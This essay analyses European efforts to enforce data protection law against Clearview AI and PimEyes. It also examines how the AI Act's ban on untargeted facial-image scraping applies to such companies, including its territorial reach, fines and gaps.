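In the Netherlands, Clearview did not object to the decision and so lost its right to appeal. Its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, nevertheless called the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and unenforceable", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over 'Illegal Database'* (2024). The decision has so far proved unenforceable.

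### Police users, directors and prosecutors

European authorities have more power over Clearview's customers than over Clearview itself. The Swedish authority fined the Swedish police and ordered them to notify the people whose data they had sent to Clearview, according to EDRi. In Belgium, the police watchdog ruled that the federal police had used the service unlawfully. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they too could face heavy fines. Its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said that Clearview's breach of the law "makes using the services of Clearview illegal", as quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*.

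This is probably the most effective measure so far, because a police force cannot ignore its own country's regulator. It may have helped keep Clearview out of the European market, where the company says it has no customers. But it does little about the database. Clearview had clients in the US, Panama, Brazil, Mexico and the Dominican Republic when the ICO fined it, and agencies there could search European faces regardless of what Dutch or Swedish police were allowed to do.

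The Dutch authority has also been investigating whether it can hold Clearview's directors personally liable. It considers directors already liable if they know their company is violating the GDPR, can stop it and choose not to. After several published decisions, Clearview's directors would find it hard to claim they didn't know. But a fine on a director who lives in New York is as hard to collect as a fine on the company. Solomon learned little about the investigation in 2025 because the authority refused to release even the names of the files.

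noyb tried criminal law instead. On 28 October 2025 it filed a complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers, as reported in Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The GDPR allows member states to add criminal penalties of their own, and Austria has done so for certain violations in section 63 of its Data Protection Act. According to noyb, this would let prosecutors pursue managers personally and use EU-wide procedures, and executives could face jail, particularly if they travel to Europe.

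Managers may well care more about that than about an unpaid corporate fine. But the complaint is only a request to prosecutors, and it is unclear whether they have taken it up. Executives could also protect themselves by staying out of Europe, and a conviction would not in itself lead to any templates being deleted.

### PimEyes and the limits of giving up

PimEyes is a face search engine that anyone can use, though it charges for some details. The Hamburg authority received a complaint about PimEyes in July 2020, while it was also handling Marx's complaint about Clearview. After more than five years, the authority concluded that PimEyes had probably acted unlawfully, but only sent the company an "information letter". Its reasons were that PimEyes was based in Dubai and did not respond to enquiries, according to noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*.

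The complainant has sued the authority with noyb's support. noyb says PimEyes had previously claimed to be in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize, and that the authority apparently never checked. PimEyes told IrpiMedia that it does not process any biometric data and that it compares images through "photo indexing".

The lawsuit is useful for the Clearview case because noyb names measures that an authority could take against a company outside the EU. It could freeze the company's funds in Europe, require its service providers to delete data, or act against its managing director. Freezing funds looks more promising against PimEyes, which sells to the public, than against Clearview, which says it sells nothing in the EU. Orders to service providers may help against both. Clearview keeps its images in a cloud database hosted by another company, and if that company does business in Europe, an authority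 might be able to order it to delete them. The legal basis for such an order is untested in Clearview's case.

Mikolasch also argues that Hamburg cannot drop the matter just because its measures might fail, and points out that other authorities fined Clearview. The legal argument is reasonable, since a regulator that acts only against companies likely to obey gives the others a reason to move to Dubai, but Clearview is a poor example of fines working.

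### EDRi's appeal to the EU

By April 2022, EDRi had already concluded that national authorities could not rein in Clearview alone and that the EU should use the AI Act to stop it. Its article that month, later updated to include the British fine, listed the actions against Clearview in Europe, Australia and Canada and said that the authorities had strong arguments for their decisions. But Clearview's chief executive was answering the fines with mocking statements, and the company was telling investors that it planned to expand into monitoring gig workers.

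When the article first appeared, the Italian fine was about two months old and the French authority had not yet imposed one, so the article was partly a prediction, which has held up well. But EDRi did not explain how the AI Act, then still a proposal, would be enforced against a company that had no office or assets in the EU and was already ignoring the GDPR.

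## Adding a ban to the fines

In January 2023, nine months after EDRi urged the EU to use the AI Act against Clearview, Jakubowska set out the legal case for a ban in more detail in an EDRi guide to remote biometric identification. Daniel Leufer and Caterina Rodelli of Access Now contributed edits. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance by comparing them with a database, possibly without their knowledge.

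### The argument of the guide

Jakubowska points out that the GDPR already forbids processing biometric data in principle. She accepts that some exceptions make sense, such as unlocking a phone with your face, because people can agree to it freely and the template stays on the phone. But people can't freely agree to a face recognition camera in a street, because they can only refuse by avoiding the street.

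Yet many companies and authorities, she writes, use the exceptions and the room for interpretation to run such systems anyway, and data protection authorities are left "chasing after them". She considers the rules for police weaker still, since the Law Enforcement Directive sets strict criteria but no clear prohibition. She concludes that the law must explicitly ban the practice. This would end the arguments about exceptions and stop governments from legalising it later. That was a real worry at the time, because in December 2022 EU ministers had agreed on a position that would have weakened the ban in the draft AI Act.

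One of Jakubowska's supporting points, that Article 9(4) of the GDPR provides for extra protection for biometric data, is weaker than it looks. That paragraph lets member states add their own conditions and does not address an EU-wide ban.

The guide is mainly about cameras in streets, shops and stations and does not mention Clearview, but much of its argument also applies to scraped databases. The point about consent is even stronger there, because people can sometimes avoid a camera but can't stop every friend and sports club from posting their picture. Jakubowska also rejects the idea that identifying people from old footage is milder than doing it live, since old footage can show where someone went and whom they met over months or years. This objection is relevant to Clearview, which works only with old pictures. She adds that misidentification becomes more likely as a database grows,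 which is a concern for one as large as Clearview's.

Her point about exceptions fits Clearview less well. The company argued that its pictures were public, but the authorities that ruled on it were not persuaded. They lacked a way to make it pay its fines or delete anything, and a clearer ban does not give them one.

### Three proposals and one ban

The 2023 guide's suggested amendments to the AI Act included a separate ban on scraping faces, which EDRi had not proposed in 2020. They also included bans on police use of private biometric databases and on remote identification systems that could operate in public places or online. Only the scraping ban became law in a form that matters for Clearview, as Article 5(1)(e).

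| Point | Guide's proposal, January 2023 | AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited act | Creating or expanding the database | Marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that does this |
| Type of database | Faces or other biometric data | Faces only |
| Material collected | Biometric data | Facial images |
| Method | Untargeted or generalised scraping, or something equivalent | Untargeted scraping |
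| Source | Social media profiles or CCTV | Anywhere on the internet, or CCTV |
| Police use of private face databases | Prohibited | No specific ban |
| Identification in online spaces | Prohibited, as in public places | No specific ban; police may not identify people live in physical public places, with exceptions |

Some of the changes to the scraping ban improved it. Under the guide's wording, Clearview could have argued that it scrapes only pictures and produces the biometric data itself. The adopted text rules out that argument by referring to "facial images". It also covers the whole internet, whereas the guide named social media profiles and relied on the phrase "equivalent methods" to cover the rest.

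Other changes narrowed the ban. This article does not stop a company from scraping voice recordings, and it applies only when an AI system is involved. The biggest loss for the Clearview case was the dropped proposal on police use of private databases, which would have covered police searches of Clearview's collection regardless of how the company had built it.

### How the scraping ban became law

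The Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act did not mention scraping. Its only biometric ban was on live identification by police in public places, with wide exceptions. That October, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution on AI in criminal law that expressed concern about Clearview by name and called for a ban on police use of private face databases. Biometric Update's *Privacy advocates urge EU to prohibit biometric mass surveillance with AI Act* describes a May 2022 open letter in which EDRi and other organisations asked for wider bans.

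The scraping ban was in the text that Parliament approved in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*. It remained in the deal reached with the member states in December 2023, as Truthout's *EU's AI Act Falls Short* reported.

Parliament's wording is close to the guide's. Both mention creating or expanding databases, untargeted scraping and CCTV footage. The similarity does not show that Jakubowska wrote the ban, because members of Parliament were drafting their own amendments when the guide came out, and it is unclear who borrowed from whom. Sarah Chander led EDRi's work on the AI Act as a whole, according to the author note to Chander and Jakubowska's *European Parliament on AI Act*. The coalition of rights groups that lobbied on the law later thanked Chander for leading it for three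 years.

Jakubowska welcomed the vote, calling it "the clearest signal yet" that Parliament had put people's rights ahead of profits and false claims of security (EUbusiness, 2023). She was referring to Parliament's biometric bans in general, especially those covering public spaces.

She was much less happy with the final Act. In EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024), which she signed as head of policy, she called the bans full of holes. Her main objection was that the Act takes a step towards legalising live face recognition in public, which no EU country had explicitly allowed before. She did see some value in lawmakers accepting, despite industry opposition, that some AI systems must be banned altogether.

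The article does not mention the scraping ban, which is a little surprising because that ban comes closer to what Jakubowska had asked for than most of the other bans do. It has no exception for the police, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out, while the ban on live identification has several.

### Scraping, storing and searching

The most detailed reading of the ban is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The Commission lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

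- somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the purpose is to create or expand a face recognition database;
- the system does this by untargeted scraping;
- the images come from the internet or from CCTV.

Clearview keeps scraping, and most of the ban's conditions are easy to apply to it. The Commission compares untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner. Its worked example, an unnamed company that scrapes faces from sites such as Facebook and Venmo and makes them searchable, closely matches Clearview. Obeying a website's instructions to crawlers would not make the scraping targeted. The company also could not get around the ban by collecting one group of people after another until it had everybody.

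Whether the scraping involves an AI system is more open to argument. The Commission says the ban does not apply where no AI is involved in the scraping. Clearview's software detects faces as it collects images, which probably counts as using AI, but a company could have a simple crawler download everything and look for the faces afterwards. A court might well treat the two steps as one system. A coalition statement published by AlgorithmWatch in January 2025 raised the general problem that a developer could escape the Act by turning an AI system into a rule-based one with the same functions.

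The first condition, that Clearview markets or uses the system in a way the Act covers, is the hardest for a regulator to establish. Offering it to European police would be enough, even free of charge and over the internet, so a trial like the one Clearview once gave a Europol task force would be risky today. If Clearview has no European clients, as it says, it is much less certain that the condition is met.

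The ban covers creating and expanding databases, and Clearview's already exists. If a database was complete before the ban took effect and has not grown through AI scraping since, the Commission refers readers to data protection law. The Future of Privacy Forum sees a possible legal gap here.

By Clearview's own figures, most of its pictures predate the ban. If the company stopped scraping tomorrow, nothing in Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act would plainly require it to delete them. The Act's prohibitions apply to AI systems regardless of when they reached the market, but that concerns the scraper, not the pictures already collected. Orders under the GDPR are still the main legal tool for getting those pictures deleted.

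The scraping ban helps only indirectly when a European police force searches Clearview's database. The Commission says that identifying someone falls under other rules. An officer who uploads a photograph isn't scraping anything, though one could argue that the force is using a system that expands a database, since Clearview sells scraping and searching as one service.

No other part of the Act bans searching old pictures either. The adopted text, as published by the Council of the EU, classes remote biometric identification as high-risk, so the systems must meet extra requirements where their use is lawful. The main obstacle is still the Law Enforcement Directive's test of strict necessity. Future of Privacy Forum doubts that untargeted scraping can meet this test, but leaves open whether European police may use a database built outside the EU. The guide's rejected amendment would have simplified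 rulings against police users, like those in Sweden and Belgium.

### Dates, fines and enforcement

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The rules on fines and supervision followed on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission, people could already ask a national court for an injunction during the six months in between. *The AI Act explained* (2025), by the Dutch law firm Holla, makes the same point and adds that, as of July 2025, no specific supervisor for the bans had been appointed.

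The maximum fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, up from €20 million or 4% under the GDPR. But the increase may not apply to Clearview. For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99(6) sets the limit at the *lower* of the two figures. A company of that size with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €1.4 million for illegal scraping, far less than the GDPR allows. Clearview is not a large company, but whether it would qualify depends on its staff and accounts.

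No authority appears to have punished anyone for face scraping under the AI Act by early December 2026. This is partly because member states were slow to set up the national bodies that are supposed to apply the Act. Lawmakers acknowledged these delays in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July.

### If the GDPR already forbade it

An obvious objection to the ban is that the GDPR already prohibited what Clearview does. The Commission says in its guidelines that no legal basis in data protection law could justify untargeted scraping for a face database. The authorities that fined the company were able to establish a breach but had trouble collecting the money. A regulator that can't collect a €20 million fine in New York won't be able to collect one of €35 million either.

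As far as Clearview's unpaid fines are concerned, this objection is right. But the AI Act does change some things that made the GDPR cases slow. A regulator no longer has to weigh Clearview's interests against those of the people in the pictures. Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach may complain under Article 85, quoted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, so a group like Homo Digitalis would not need to find a member whose face is in the database first. (The authority only has to take the complaint into account in its supervision, which is a weaker duty than a data protection authority has.)

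When a case crosses borders, a national authority informs the Commission and the other national authorities, and the Commission can decide whether the system is prohibited. Under the GDPR, each authority had to deal with Clearview separately. A single European ruling would save the other authorities from repeating the work, though it would not make Clearview pay.

However, a ban leaves more room for dispute than Jakubowska's argument suggests. The Commission wants the prohibitions interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high, and lawyers could contest each of the four conditions. One example is whether scraping is "targeted". The Commission treats a search engine that looks online for one uploaded face as targeted scraping. PimEyes may still fall under the ban, because it says it uses "photo indexing", and an index collected in advance looks a lot like a database.

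### A US company with US clients

The more serious problem is where the AI Act applies. The GDPR's monitoring rule depends on where the people in the pictures are, while *Article 2* of the EU AI Act depends on where a company markets or uses the system, or where its output is used. A foreign company is covered if it supplies the system in the EU or if somebody uses the system's output there.

Suppose a police officer in Panama searches Clearview for a Spanish tourist. On the reading of European regulators and the British Upper Tribunal, collecting pictures that show the tourist's life in Spain counts as monitoring, so data protection law applies to Clearview. The AI Act is harder to apply, because Clearview ran its scraper in the US and the officer used the result in Panama, with no obvious connection to the EU market. Article 2 does list "affected persons" in the EU, but this more naturally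 describes who may rely on the Act than which foreign companies must obey it.

If the officer sends the match to Spain, the case changes, though perhaps not by much. Article 2 covers output that "is used" in the EU, while its explanatory recital refers to output "intended to be used" there. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024), an article in a data protection journal, calls the difference material. Clearview would prefer the recital, since it could say that it never intended a European force to see the result. Article 2's wording should normally prevail, but Clearview could still say that the match is the output of its search program, whereas the ban concerns the scraper.

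Article 2(4) also exempts foreign authorities that use AI under police cooperation agreements with the EU or its members, provided there are adequate safeguards for people's rights. According to the European Commission, this exemption may extend to private companies that carry out specific tasks for those authorities. European police who receive a match must still comply with EU law. A separate exemption covers systems used exclusively for national security.

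So the AI Act probably reaches Clearview less well than the GDPR does, but it is more useful against a European imitator. A company that ran the same scraper from Warsaw or Lisbon would be using it in the EU, even if all its clients were American, and an authority could collect the fine. The company might still be able to sell the scraper itself abroad. AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis to which Jakubowska contributed, criticises the Act for not stopping European companies from exporting systems that are banned at home.

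### Could new rules weaken the old ones?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, has warned that common EU rules could weaken existing protection. They can limit what individual countries may add, and a practice the new law does not ban may start to look permitted.

The text of the Act is a fairly good answer for scraping. Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive in place, and the Commission says that companies may not use the bans or their exceptions to justify breaking other laws. Clearview can't justify keeping its old pictures on the grounds that the AI Act does not require their deletion.

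The warning applies more strongly to cameras. The Commission says the AI Act takes precedence over the directive's article on biometric data when police identify people live, and that it regulates the matter exhaustively. Data protection law still applies in full to searches of old footage, but the coalition worried that the AI Act might allow these on suspicion of any crime, which it read as a lower threshold than data protection law sets. Jakubowska had feared something like this since before the Act was finished, which helps explain why its bans reassured her so little.

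EDRi has responded since 2024 by continuing to work with both sets of rules. That May it published *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), a guide for activists and civil society groups. Jakubowska had announced that the guide would list more than ten openings for advocacy, and she urged campaigners to keep the Act's loopholes out of national law. This is a practical aim because police may use the exceptions for live identification only where a national law allows it.

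EDRi joined the coalition that asked the Commission in January 2025 to make its guidelines on scraping stricter. Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge priority to human rights in AI Act implementation* reported that the groups named Clearview and PimEyes when they warned of loopholes in the ban. The guidelines, published a few weeks later, include the example that closely fits Clearview, but also the passage on existing databases.

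The list of prohibitions can still grow. The Commission has to review it every year, and the amending regulation of July 2026 added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. Lawmakers could add a ban on police use of private face databases to the Act in the same way, if EDRi can win enough votes for it.
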